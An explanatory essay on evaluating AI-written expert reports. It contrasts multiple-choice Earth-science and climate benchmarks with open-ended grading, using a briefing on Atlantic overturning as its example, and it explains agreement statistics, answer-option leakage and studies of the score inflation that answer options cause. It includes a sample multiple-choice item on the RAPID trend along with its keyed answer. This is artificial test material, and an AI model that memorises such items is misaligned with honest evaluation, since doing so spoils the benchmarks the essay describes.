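# Judging long expert reports written by AI: what multiple-choice benchmarks miss and how open-ended grading compares

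## What a good expert report is, and what it means to measure it

Developers often test a language model's specialist knowledge with multiple-choice questions, in which the test's author marks one option as correct and writes the others, called distractors, to be wrong. Many users instead want a report of several hundred words or more that selects, weighs and explains evidence for a reader. Whether a multiple-choice score predicts the quality of such a report is a measurement problem, and people who study school examinations have worked on versions of it for more than a century.

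Suppose a national climate service has to choose a model to draft briefings for government officials. It has scores for five candidates, all from multiple-choice tests on Earth science and climate. Whether it should choose the model with the highest score depends on what the service wants from a briefing, so it helps to look at an example briefing.

### A briefing on the Atlantic overturning

The example here is an invented assignment to write 1,500 words on whether the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) is weakening, for an official with no training in oceanography. The AMOC is the system of currents that carries warm water north at the surface of the Atlantic and colder water south below (Terhaar, Vogt and Foukal, 2025, *Atlantic overturning inferred from air-sea heat fluxes indicates no decline*). I chose this topic because competent people disagree about it in print and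 because a model's attempt at it has been published. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026), 13 climate scientists revised an AMOC assessment that a system running on Google's Gemini models had first drafted. The paper shows some of the model's sentences beside the scientists' replacements.

An official needs an expert report to be accurate, complete, specific and clear, and to state its uncertainty. These five criteria come from *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024), which drew on science communication research to rate models' short answers about climate. The report also needs traceable sources and coherence, which matter more in 1,500 words than in the three or four sentences rated in that paper.

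- Accuracy: the statements are true, including statements about what scientists think. The RAPID array, a line of instruments across the Atlantic at 26°N, has measured the AMOC since 2004. Rahmstorf and Caesar (2026), in *The balance of evidence indicates a slowing AMOC*, calculate from its data a weakening of 0.95 sverdrups (Sv) per decade, one sverdrup being a million cubic metres of water per second. A briefing can give that number correctly and still misreport the field. Gemini's draft had it that "the scientific community has achieved consensus that the AMOC is weakening"; the scientists changed this to evidence that it "may have weakened".
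- Completeness: nothing is missing that would change the reader's mind. Terhaar and colleagues inferred the AMOC's strength from the heat passing between sea and air and found no decline since the 1960s. Rahmstorf and Caesar object that a better way of calculating those heat flows does show a weakening. The official needs the finding and the objection. Gemini's draft had neither, and the scientists had to add the heat-flow evidence themselves.
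- Specificity: where, when and how much. "The AMOC has weakened considerably" is of little use to anyone. Rahmstorf and Caesar put the weakening at about 2.3 Sv since around 1950 and 1.4 Sv since 1993 (median estimates), and they confine the claim to latitudes south of 45°N, because the circulation farther north can move the opposite way.
- Stated uncertainty: how sure the evidence allows one to be, and of which claim. Rahmstorf and Caesar call a past and ongoing slowing at least "very likely", which in the vocabulary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) means a probability above 90%. The scientists in the Gemini project had "Low Confidence" in attributing a long-term decline solely to human influence. Levke Caesar is an author of both papers, and there is no contradiction: whether the AMOC is slowing and whether people are the only cause are separate questions. A briefing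 that runs them together is wrong however many hedges it contains.
- Traceable sources: the reader can get from each claim to a document that supports it. One sentence in the Gemini draft rested claims about two different kinds of study on a single reference. The scientists gave each kind its own.
- Coherence: the conclusion follows from the evidence. The RAPID trend has a p-value of 0.17, short of the conventional threshold for statistical significance. A writer could report this correctly and then conclude that the AMOC is stable, and every fact in the paragraph would be right while the argument failed. A non-significant slowing is weak evidence of slowing; it is not evidence against it.
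- Clarity: the official can follow the text at one reading, without jargon. Tone belongs here too. The scientists replaced "catastrophic" climate shifts with "rapid and potentially long-lasting" ones.

Coherence is the hardest of these to check sentence by sentence, since it concerns how the pieces combine. Rahmstorf and Caesar give an example with illustrative figures. They start with even odds that the AMOC has slowed since 1993. They assume that the patch of cooling south of Greenland had a 75% chance of appearing if the AMOC slowed and a 33% chance if it did not, so observing it raises the probability of slowing to 69%. An independent signal in South Atlantic salinity, with chances of 80% and 20%, raises it above 90%. Neither observation is conclusive, but together they justify a fairly firm statement. An official needs a briefing to draw that conclusion, not just list the two observations.

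### The same subject as a multiple-choice item

An item on the same measurements might run as follows.

Between 2004 and 2024, the trend in AMOC strength at the RAPID array was:

A. a strengthening of about 1 Sv per decade  
B. a weakening of about 1 Sv per decade  
C. a weakening of about 5 Sv per decade  
D. a weakening of about 10 Sv per decade

The correct answer is B. Choosing it is some evidence that the model is accurate on one fact, and of a little specificity, since B, C and D differ only in size. It gives no evidence about completeness, sources, coherence or clarity, because the model returned only a letter.

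Uncertainty is harder to test. An item could ask what probability the IPCC attaches to "very likely", but that tests whether the model knows the convention, not whether it would apply it unprompted. The format also tends to exclude uncertainty. An obvious extra option for the item above is "no statistically significant trend". With a p-value of 0.17, that option is also true, so the item would no longer have a single correct answer, and a careful item writer would delete the option. The item then leaves out the uncertainty that the official would want explained.

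The score still has some value. A hundred items cover far more facts than one briefing does, and a model that cannot pick the right answer without looking it up is a risky author. A low score is therefore probably a fair warning, but a high score leaves five of the seven qualities untested. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs*, argue that the format struggles to test even knowledge fully, though they would repair it rather than abandon it.

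### Why testing took up multiple choice

Multiple choice was introduced to remedy bad grading. Davidson's *A Short History of Standardised Tests* recounts that Frederick Kelly, an American educator, finished a dissertation in 1914 on how much teachers' marks varied. Schools were also short of people to do the marking. American secondary enrolment had grown from 200,000 in 1890 to more than 1.5 million, according to The Japan Times' *Model T testing in the internet age* (2011), and the First World War then drew teachers away. Kelly's Kansas Silent Reading Test of 1915 let pupils select an answer instead of composing one. One item, reprinted in *The History of Educational Measurement* by Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), has the pupil draw a line around "apples" or "oranges", whichever has the thinner peel. Anyone could mark that in a second, and any two markers would agree. The US Army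 soon adopted the format for most of its Alpha intelligence test, part of a wartime programme that examined about 1.7 million men, and civilian schools followed with group tests of their own. Kelly's two complaints about essays, that marking them is slow and that markers differ, also apply to grading a written briefing, so every open-ended method has to deal with them.

### Validity and reliability

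Kelly's remedy improved reliability, the degree to which repeated grading of the same text gives the same score. Construct validity is a different property, the degree to which a score measures the quality its makers claim it measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a construct as a quantity that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly, such as mathematical reasoning or skill at writing briefings.

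A test can be reliable without being valid. Word count is a perfectly reliable score for a briefing, but it doesn't measure the briefing's quality. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, describe multiple choice as a reliable measure of performance on multiple-choice tests but a poor measure of the ability to generate answers. The opposite problem arises when an oceanographer reads each briefing once and marks it out of ten. The mark reflects the right qualities, perhaps all seven, but a colleague might give the same text two points less, and so might the same oceanographer a week later.

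Low reliability is easier to fix than low validity. If the oceanographers' marks scatter around a sound judgement, averaging several of them removes much of the scatter, though it takes more expert hours. Adding multiple-choice items, however many, provides no further evidence about coherence. But low reliability also limits validity. In classical test theory, a score's correlation with any other quantity cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, so a single grading with a reliability of 0.49 can correlate at most 0.7 with true quality, however good the grader's judgement.

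People who build tests for language models often don't show that the tests measure what they are meant to measure, a property called construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, or standard tests, from leading conferences up to 2024. Multiple choice appeared in 40% of them, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks (drafting a briefing would be one). Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

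### Do two tests rank the models alike?

Evidence for a measure's validity includes convergence, meaning that it gives similar results to other measures of the same construct, and discrimination, meaning that it correlates less with measures of other things. If oceanographers' grades for briefings correlate as strongly with length as with any separate test of quality, the graders may simply be rewarding length.

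Since the service wants to pick a model, what it cares about most is order. Spearman's rho is a rank correlation: it runs from −1, when two tests put the models in opposite orders, to 1, when the orders are identical. To compute it without ties, take each model's difference in rank between the tests, square the differences, add them up to get S, and calculate

rho = 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models. Say that the five candidates rank A, B, C, D, E on multiple choice and B, A, C, E, D on briefings. Four models have moved by one place, so S is 4 and rho is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. That looks high. Yet the service, going by multiple choice, would buy A when B writes better. And five models are very few: of the 120 possible orders, eight give a rho of 0.8 or more, so pure shuffling would do as well about once in fifteen tries.

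### Do two graders agree?

Rho compares rankings of models. To assess the grading itself, the service must also measure whether two graders reach the same verdict on the same text, and the raw percentage of matching verdicts can greatly overstate how well they agree. Suppose an expert and a model judge (a language model that grades another model's text) each decide whether a briefing meets 100 separate criteria.

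| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert passes | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Expert fails | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 75 passes and 10 fails, or 85%. But both pass most things, and two graders with those habits would often coincide without reading a word. If each handed out passes at random at its own rate, both would pass 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of the criteria and both would fail 0.20 × 0.15 = 3%, which makes 71% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room that the graders actually fill:

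kappa = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.48.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. A judge that passed every criterion would agree with this expert 80% of the time and have a kappa of 0, so 85% agreement is less impressive than it looks. The table also shows that the judge missed half of the 20 faults the expert found, which no single coefficient would show.

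Scott's pi uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance. It averages the two graders' pass rates, here 82.5%, and assumes that both grade at that rate. Chance agreement is then 0.825² + 0.175², again about 71%, and pi is also 0.48. The coefficients differ when one grader is much harsher than the other. Suppose two graders agree on 50 passes and 20 fails and disagree on 30 criteria. If the disagreements split evenly, 15 each way, kappa and pi are both 0.34. If the expert passed all 30 and the judge failed them, pi stays at 0.34 while kappa rises to 0.40, so the judge gets a higher kappa when its bias is consistent. Chandak and colleagues prefer pi for this reason.

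There is no general threshold for good enough agreement, but a judge shouldn't be expected to match an expert perfectly, because experts disagree with each other. When Bean and colleagues had their own experts review a sample of 46 papers twice, a related chance-corrected coefficient averaged 0.52 across 30 questions. A judge's agreement with one expert means little unless we know how closely a second expert would have agreed with the first on the same criteria.

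### Three ways to grade the briefing itself

Reference-based scoring compares the text with an answer that specialists already accept as good. In rubric grading, a person or an AI model checks the text against a written list of criteria, usually with points attached. In specialist review, people trained in the field grade, annotate or correct the text.

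## How Earth-science and climate question sets are made, and what they ask

The climate service's five scores would come from question sets such as ClimaQA, which a group at the University of California, San Diego built from graduate textbooks. Most later sets use a version of the same method, in which a language model turns a piece of text into questions and specialists check them. This method largely determines what the questions can cover.

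### From a textbook passage to a question

For *ClimaQA*, Manivannan, Jafari and colleagues (2024) collected 18 books from the virtual bookshelf of a professor of atmospheric physics. They wrote questions from five of them: a general textbook on atmospheric science, one on aerosols (fine airborne particles), one on clouds, one on geostatistics, and a classic text on the calculus of variations, included to test technical ability.

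1. Software picks a random passage of about 2,000 characters and retrieves related passages.
2. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, reads the passages and writes a question with its answer. For a multiple-choice item it also writes three distractors, which should be plausible and, if possible, true statements that fail to answer the question.
3. The model rewrites some questions into harder variants. One kind needs several steps of reasoning and another poses a hypothetical scenario. The passages must still contain everything needed for the answer.
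4. Hand-written rules and a language model screen out suspect items. This step matters because GPT-3.5-turbo got about 25% of its own multiple-choice questions wrong with the passages in front of it, often because the question or its answer was scientifically inaccurate.
5. Climate scientists review the remaining items in a web application and accept or reject each one.

The scientists accepted 245 of 292 multiple-choice items and 161 of 181 free-form ones, so they rejected about one multiple-choice item in six even after screening. For another 160 fill-in items, the model wrote a plain statement and the scientists chose which term to blank out. These 566 items make up ClimaQA-Gold. (One sentence in the paper swaps 245 and 161, but its tables agree on the counts given here.) The makers then trained a second model on the scientists' verdicts and used it to produce ClimaQA-Silver, 3,000 more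 items that no person has reviewed.

Manivannan and colleagues illustrate the levels of difficulty starting with the question "What is a crucial factor to ensure when collecting data for calibration purposes?" The correct option is consistency in equipment and procedure. The wrong options are to change the solution, the location or the equipment between sessions. A reader who remembers school laboratory work can answer this without knowing any climate science. The reasoning variant asks why consistency matters, and the hypothetical one asks what happens to accuracy if someone changes the equipment between sessions.

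Other items do require knowledge of the subject. In one fill-in item, the missing word is "geopotential", and the sentence describes how the thickness of an atmospheric layer depends on its temperature, a standard relation in meteorology.

The makers told models to answer the free-form items in two sentences at most. One item is about how distance from the Sun affects surface pressure on Mars. The reference answer gives 7.0 hectopascals in the southern winter, when Mars is farthest from the Sun, and 9.0 in the southern summer. A specialist would probably start with the mechanism, which the reference answer leaves out. Carbon dioxide freezes onto the polar caps in the cold and returns to the air when temperatures rise.

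### From a research paper to a question

For wider coverage, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built *EarthSE* from about 100,000 research papers. They sorted the papers by keyword into five "spheres" (air, water, ice, rock and life) and used lists of unwanted keywords, such as "ice cream" for the ice sphere, to exclude irrelevant papers. Earth-Iron, a set of 4,133 questions across 114 sub-disciplines, draws on the whole collection. The harder Earth-Silver draws on about 10,000 papers from high-impact journals, and Earth-Gold draws on the most cited tenth of those.

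Earth-Iron and Earth-Silver come from the same pipeline. A small model reads each paper's abstract and picks the most suitable of 11 tasks, such as calculation, explaining a term or designing an experiment. GPT-4 then reads the paper and writes a multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in or free-response question, along with an answer and a step-by-step explanation. GPT-4 is instructed to select one specific detail rather than "generalize the entire paper into a question."

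After cleaning the questions, Xu and colleagues removed every one that their test models got right more than 80% of the time, and had experts decide which of those between 60% and 80% to keep. This makes the sets better at separating strong models from weak ones. But a score of 55% on Earth-Silver doesn't show what share of any subject a model knows, because Xu and colleagues had removed many of the questions that models could already answer.

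The free-response answers are longer than ClimaQA's. One sample question is about what happens to aerosol particles as cloud drops merge, and its reference answer explains a single mechanism in four sentences, or about 120 words.

Xu and colleagues added Earth-Gold because they thought questions with settled answers suit tests of basic knowledge but miss the open-ended part of research, in which scientists criticise existing methods and try to improve them. They broke each highly cited paper into four parts: earlier methods, the limitations of those methods, the paper's own method, and its limitations. GPT-4 turned these parts into a two-exchange conversation. A user first asks for a summary of earlier work and its shortcomings, then for a new method and its likely drawbacks. Domain experts removed the vague conversations.

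This is fairly close to the climate service's assignment, since it requires a judgement about a body of work. But one sample request is for a "comprehensive overview of the existing literature" on how a sedimentary rock's chance of being destroyed changes with its age. The reference answer is about 90 words long and discusses one researcher, Gregor. GPT-4 could hardly have covered more, because it had only one paper's account of the earlier work.

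### The later sets

*AtmosSci-Bench* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) starts from existing problems in graduate textbooks and examinations. Specialists turned these into 67 templates by replacing the numbers with variables, and set a plausible range for each variable. A Python program, drafted by GPT-4o and corrected by the specialists, computes the right answer for any values. Changing the numbers makes it harder for a model to succeed by remembering a published solution. The wrong options come from deliberate errors, such as swapping two variables, so many of them are numbers that a real mistake could produce. Where those errors yield nothing physically sensible, the wrong options are double, triple or quadruple the right answer. The first version was entirely multiple-choice, and the NeurIPS version adds open-ended questions for a "deeper analysis of conceptual understanding".

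Two sets test whether models can interpret images. *OmniEarth-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has 109 tasks on satellite images and other observations, with subjects ranging from typhoons to the distribution of bird species. Specialists designed the tasks because the ones hired annotators proposed were too easy. GPT-4o, for example, scored 97.7% on one about maximum precipitation. *MSEarth* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses figures from research papers. Captions alone give little information about what a figure shows, so the researchers had GPT-4o expand each caption with the relevant discussion from the paper, then generated questions from the expanded captions.

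*EVE* (Atrio, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for Earth science and satellite observation, developed within a European Space Agency initiative. People and models wrote candidate test questions, which 25 recruited specialists then reviewed and refined. The set is split almost evenly between multiple-choice and open-ended items, but the open-ended answers can be very short. For example, when asked what the calving front of an ice stream is, a model should reply that it is "the point where icebergs are lost from a glacier". For 418 of the open-ended items, the model also receives source documents. In a further 2,326 items, the model must judge whether a given answer contains a fabricated claim.

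*MMClima* (Sheikh, Abid and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 104,000 items, many times more than EVE's set. Nearly all of them come from Wikipedia articles and YouTube transcripts, and the rest from figures by the IPCC and the website Our World in Data. One model breaks the text into single factual claims, software checks these against other sources, and a second model turns each surviving claim into a question. A typical item asks where Hurricane Rick ranked in intensity among the tropical cyclones of 2009 (it came second). *MMClima* describes every item as expert-validated. Five specialists spent a little over 210 hours on this and agreed closely with one another on a sample (a kappa of 0.83). If they looked at every item, they spent about seven seconds on each, which is enough time to spot a badly worded question but rarely enough to check a fact.

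| Set | Multiple-choice items | Open-ended items | Length of open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClimaQA-Gold, by Manivannan and colleagues | 245 | 161 | Two sentences at most |
| Earth-Iron, by Xu and colleagues | Part of 4,133 | Part of 4,133 | About 120 words in one sample |
| AtmosSci-Bench, first version, by Li and colleagues | 67 templates, with new numbers for each test | None | None |
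| OmniEarth-Bench, by Wang and colleagues | 27,082 | 27,082, plus 76 captions | Captions average 133.5 words |
| MSEarth test set, by Zhao and colleagues | 2,784 | 1,411, plus 3,000 captions | Expanded captions average 136 words |
| EVE, by Atrio and colleagues | 1,692 | 1,675 | A phrase to a short paragraph in the samples |
| MMClima, text only, by Sheikh and colleagues | 40,022 | 28,643 | One sentence in the samples |

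AIMS's *AtmosSci-Bench* page, part of a Stanford database of test results, lists 2,310 items for the two formats together. OmniEarth-Bench has 27,082 multiple-choice questions and 27,082 open-ended ones, but only 29,855 items in all, so the open-ended questions must be the multiple-choice ones without their options.

### What the questions leave out

Of the seven qualities of a good briefing, these sets test accuracy most thoroughly. They also test specificity, since many fill-in items require an exact figure or term. Free-form answers give a grader some evidence of clarity and coherence, but two sentences are too short to reveal many flaws in an argument. The sets barely test completeness, stated uncertainty or traceable sources.

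This follows from how people build the sets. Each pipeline starts from a passage, a paper or a claim and requires the answer to be in it. Sheikh and colleagues describe their items as "single-evidence grounded" and reasonably count this as a strength, because anyone can check where an answer came from. But a question that rests on one piece of evidence can't test whether a model can weigh that evidence against other evidence.

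If the two papers on the Atlantic overturning went through EarthSE's pipeline, the one by Terhaar and colleagues could yield a question whose correct answer is that the circulation has not declined since the 1960s. Rahmstorf and Caesar's could yield one whose correct answer is that it is slowing. Both questions could survive the cleaning steps that Xu and colleagues describe, because those steps do not compare papers. GPT-4's instructions also forbid phrases such as "according to the paper" and require it to turn a paper's analysis into independent statements, so each disputed finding would read as settled fact. A model that replied that oceanographers disagree, which is the reply the climate service would want, would risk losing the mark on both questions.

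Three question sets are partial exceptions. One of EarthSE's 11 tasks is to name key publications on a subject. OmniEarth-Bench offers "Unable to decide" as an option, which lets a model decline to answer but not say how confident it is. *Unfolding the Interdisciplinary Complexities of Climate Science* (2026) introduces ClimaBench, a set covering 19 disciplines that tests coherence directly by having graders score the reasoning behind some answers separately from the conclusion.

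Cui, Yin and colleagues (2026) object in *EarthVerse* that most Earth-science tests begin after someone has chosen the evidence. Each of their 405 tasks concerns a real disaster or extreme event and gives the model a folder of typically about 34 files, without identifying the relevant ones. The files include station records, satellite products and agency reports, which may cover different hours or areas. In a task on the 2021 heat wave in the Pacific Northwest, the model has to distinguish a direct hourly record from a coarser aggregate before doing some elementary arithmetic.

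Cui and colleagues divide each answer into required points, about 27 per task. The best of the 25 systems they tested got 84.65% of the points on average, but no system reached 95% of the points on more than 34.81% of the tasks. The second number matters more to someone commissioning reports, because a system can get most of the facts right and still leave an important gap or error in most of its investigations. A test made of separate questions would show only that the system got most of the facts right.

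Even EarthVerse requires a structured scientific answer rather than a text for an official to read. Its conflicts are mainly between measurements, whereas the dispute over the Atlantic is about how to interpret measurements. *ClimAgent* (2026), however, does include graded reports. It introduces another set also called ClimaBench, built from 1,000 publications and official reports, and both models and human experts grade the "final solution report" that a system submits. That report presents the results of a data analysis, so it is probably closer to a laboratory write-up than to a briefing.

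### Why the makers use multiple choice

The most common reason for using multiple choice is that answers can be graded exactly. In ClimaQA, a model returns one letter, and a computer compares it with the answer key. Li and colleagues argue that the usual automatic measures for free text mainly detect superficial similarity, while fixed options leave less room for ambiguity. Wang and colleagues concede that open-ended questions are closer to how people use models, but they value multiple choice because it makes scores comparable across models.

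Another reason is coverage. Earth-Iron spans 114 sub-disciplines, and testing them all with reports would require readers competent in each one. ClimaQA lists the small size of its expert-checked set as a limitation, even though its scientists only had to accept or reject short items. It also lists its reliance on five textbooks as a limitation.

A multiple-choice item in ClimaQA requires only one letter of output, whereas a full EarthVerse evaluation of one leading model takes about 17 rounds of work per task and costs more than $2,500. ClimAgent limits its development and test sets to 12.5% of the full collection each for lack of resources, since a single prediction task can take hours.

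These are sound reasons for using multiple choice to test broad knowledge. Ease of grading is probably also why the open-ended answers are so short. Checking whether a reply matches a nine-word definition of a calving front is much simpler than judging the quality of 1,500 words on the Atlantic.

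## Why choosing the right option is easier than producing the answer

Options make a question easier to grade, and usually easier to answer too. In the earlier item on the RAPID trend, a model can rule out option D using only the fact that the AMOC carries roughly 17 Sv, because a weakening of 10 Sv per decade would have stopped it within twenty years. Headlines about a slowing circulation are enough to rule out A. That leaves two options, even if the model has never learned the measured trend. If the question had no options, the same information would not be enough to give the figure.

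### Producing an answer and separating it from wrong ones

Chandak and colleagues put the difference formally. Call the question Q, and let A(Q) be the set of all texts that answer it correctly. A model that sees only the question returns a response R, and the response is correct if

R ∈ A(Q),

meaning that it falls anywhere in that set. The set may hold hundreds of paraphrases ("a decline of about 1 Sv per decade", "roughly 0.95 Sv weaker every ten years"), but it is tiny beside the set of all texts the model could have written. A multiple-choice item supplies Q together with one member of A(Q) and a few texts from outside it. The model no longer has to find a correct answer. It has to separate one from a handful of wrong ones, with a guarantee that a correct one is there.

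Multiple-choice items are easier because one option is guaranteed to be correct. A model that could judge whether any single answer is right could solve every item by checking the options one at a time. But a model that always picks the best of four options may be unable to tell whether an answer presented alone is right, which is how claims appear in a draft briefing.

Producing an answer can be easier than verifying one. If a question has a single correct answer, a model that can produce it can also check any other answer by comparison, whereas a model that can only check would have to try candidate texts until one passed. But producing gets easier as the number of correct answers grows. Anyone can draw two networks with different structures by giving one three links and the other four, but deciding whether two large networks drawn by somebody else have the same structure can take far more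 work. So the claim in this section's heading is safest for questions with few correct answers, which make up most benchmarks.

Chandak and colleagues measured the difference on the hardest level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems that exists both with and without answer options. Software can check the free answers exactly. For a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, picking the right option was a poor predictor of solving the same problem without options, with a chance-corrected agreement (Scott's pi) of only 0.26. In 85% of the mismatches, the model picked the right option but got the problem wrong without options.

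### What the options give away

Chandak and colleagues tested how much the answer options reveal by themselves. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer without seeing the question, then evaluated it on items that were not in its training data. On MMLU, a widely used test spanning 57 subjects, it scored 39%, where guessing among four options would give 25%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with ten options, it scored 41%, where guessing would give 10%.

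Some clues in the answer options are obvious once pointed out. One MMLU-Pro question asks which cell components bacteria lack, and the correct option lists six while most of the others list three. Another asks for a change in entropy, and the correct option is "0" with no unit while the other nine are in joules per kelvin.

MMLU-Pro added wrong options written by GPT-4-Turbo, partly to make guessing harder, but kept the correct answers from the original sources. When the right and wrong options have different authors, a classifier can use any difference in style to tell them apart. Balepur and colleagues' 2025 critique of multiple-choice testing identifies the same problem in HellaSwag, a commonsense test that pairs human-written answers with model-written wrong ones, and recommends that a single author or process produce every option.

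That advice helps but may not be enough. YourBench, a tool that has a language model write the question and all the options from a document, produced an imitation of MMLU on which the options-only classifier scored 61%. Perhaps a model writes differently when stating something true than when inventing something false. ClimaQA's pipeline is closer to YourBench's than to MMLU-Pro's, since GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the question, the answer and the distractors. The climate service could run an options-only test on ClimaQA, which takes little effort, before relying on the scores.

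Model-written distractors can also have the opposite flaw of being correct. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check 12 multiple-choice sets and several revised versions against rules that educators use for writing test items. From MMLU to MMLU-Pro, the share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%. In one MMLU-Pro question about how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, the keyed answer is "zero" and a model-written distractor is "does not change", which means the same thing. Models score lower on MMLU-Pro partly because of items like this.

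### Do models use these clues when they can see the question?

An options-only score shows that the options contain clues to the answer, and Chandak and colleagues claim no more than that. They trained their classifier specifically to find these clues, and without that training the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that can also read the question may not need the clues.

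Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested whether some models owe their high scores to clues in the options. They used pairs of questions that share the same two options but have opposite answers. For example, one question asks what some aerosols block to lower temperatures, another asks what increases moisture, and the options for both are "the sun" and "rain". A model that ignores the question must get half of such items wrong, so models that relied on clues more than others should have dropped down the ranking on the 820 paired questions. The ranking of the 12 models barely changed. With five worked examples in the prompt, Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of models keep their order, was 0.88, which means that about four of the 66 pairs swapped places. This is decent evidence that no model relied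 on clues much more than the others, though it would not reveal a habit that all of them shared equally. The models also all date from 2024 or earlier.

Newer models can often choose the right option without seeing the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025), GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions, when it saw only the answer options. The researchers also read 180 explanations that three other models wrote before choosing. Some of the reasoning was as shallow as critics had feared; for example, one model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. But often the model used the options to infer the question, then answered it. The guessed question matched the real one 83% of the time when the model chose the right option this way, and 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one. The researchers treat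 the explanations as soft evidence because they may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

The distinction changes the estimate of how many items are faulty. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, models in the *BenchMarker* study could answer 83% of items from the options alone. After Balepur and colleagues excluded cases where the models had correctly inferred the question, 6% remained.

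Working out a missing question from its answer options takes knowledge, and calling it cheating is unfair. But it shows that the options carry a lot of information, which an AI doesn't get when an official asks it for a briefing on the AMOC.

### The same 670 problems, with and without options

The most direct evidence in Earth science comes from Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*. They introduce AtmosCoder-Bench, 436 textbook problems in atmospheric science that a model must answer by writing a program. To measure the effect of offering answer options, however, they used 670 questions from another group's benchmark, AtmosSci-Bench, which has 67 question templates, each filled in with ten sets of numbers.

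Each model answered every problem in two forms. In the multiple-choice form, it saw four options and returned a letter. In the other form, it saw no options and wrote a short Python function, which Ran and colleagues executed. They counted the output as correct if it fell within 5% of the reference value. They tested three of the models in both forms themselves. For the other three, they used the multiple-choice scores that the AtmosSci-Bench team had published.

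Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 94.5% with answer options and 60.0% without them. Four other explanations for this gap need to be addressed before it can be attributed to the options.

A strict grading tolerance does not explain most of the models' failures. When Ran and colleagues regraded the same outputs with tolerances of 10% and 20%, Gemini's score rose to 61.0% and 61.9% respectively, and no model gained more than 3.4 points.

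**Luck.** A model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option items right. Suppose that it knows the answers to a share k of the items and guesses blindly on the rest. Its expected score is then

p = k + (1 − k)/4,

and solving for k gives the standard correction for chance:

k = (p − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4).

For Gemini this is (0.945 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 92.7%. That is 30.8 points higher than the 61.9% it scored at the loosest tolerance when it had to compute the answers. The formula has the same form as Cohen's kappa.

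The correction removes only the gain from blind guessing. A model that can answer 60% of the questions without seeing the options, and can narrow each of the others to two options and guess, would score 80% on average. The formula corrects this to 73.3%, which is still 13 points too high. Much of a gap that remains after the correction can therefore come from guessing by elimination.

**Faulty answer keys** turned out to be the most important explanation. Ran and colleagues had two models audit the templates and two models from different developers solve the problems without seeing the key. One model did both jobs. The researchers flagged a template only if both auditors objected and the two solvers either agreed on an answer that differed from the key or disagreed with each other. After a check for answers that differed only in their units, 19 of the 67 templates remained flagged, a high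 number for a published test that specialists had helped to write.

A wrong answer key lowers scores more when a model must compute the answer than when it chooses from options. A model that computes the correct value gets no credit, because the key is wrong. Given options, the same model often picks the keyed one anyway, because it is the closest to the value it calculated. Removing the templates judged faulty leaves 480 items. On these, Gemini's score rises from 61.9% to 79.8% when it computes the answer, but only from 94.5% to 96.5% when it chooses from options. The corrected gap falls to 15.5 points, about half its former size.

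| Model | With options | Corrected for chance | Computed, within 20% | Gap, all 670 items | Gap, 480 unflagged items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 94.5% | 92.7% | 61.9% | 30.8 | 15.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.5% | 84.7% | 55.7% | 29.0 | Not available |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 84.1% | 45.8% | 38.3 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 73.5% | 53.0% | 20.5 | 12.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.3% | 51.1% | 29.6% | 21.5 | Not available |
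| Qwen-2.5-72B | 57.0% | 42.7% | 21.9% | 20.8 | Not available |

Ran and colleagues report in their abstract that answer options inflate accuracy by 12 to 39 points. The upper end of that range includes the effect of wrong answer keys, so 12 to 27 points is the better estimate, though it is based on only three models and may still be somewhat high. Gemini scores 96.0% on AtmosCoder-Bench's own 436 problems, whose answers the researchers checked far more thoroughly, but only about 80% on the 480 problems that passed the audit. Those 480 may be harder, but the audit was deliberately cautious about rejecting templates and could have missed some flawed ones.

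A model might get the physics right and still write a program that fails. To test this, Ran and colleagues gave several models the 436 problems both as programming tasks and as ordinary questions to work through in prose. GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning scored 90.8% in code and 88.1% in prose, and DeepSeek-V4-flash scored 81.7% and 83.1%. These differences are too small to explain a gap of 12 points or more. The researchers did not run Gemini in prose, so the argument for that model rests on analogy with others of similar ability. Having to write code does lower the scores of models that program poorly. ClimateGPT-13B, a model adapted to climate science, scored 0.8% in code and 3.7% in prose.

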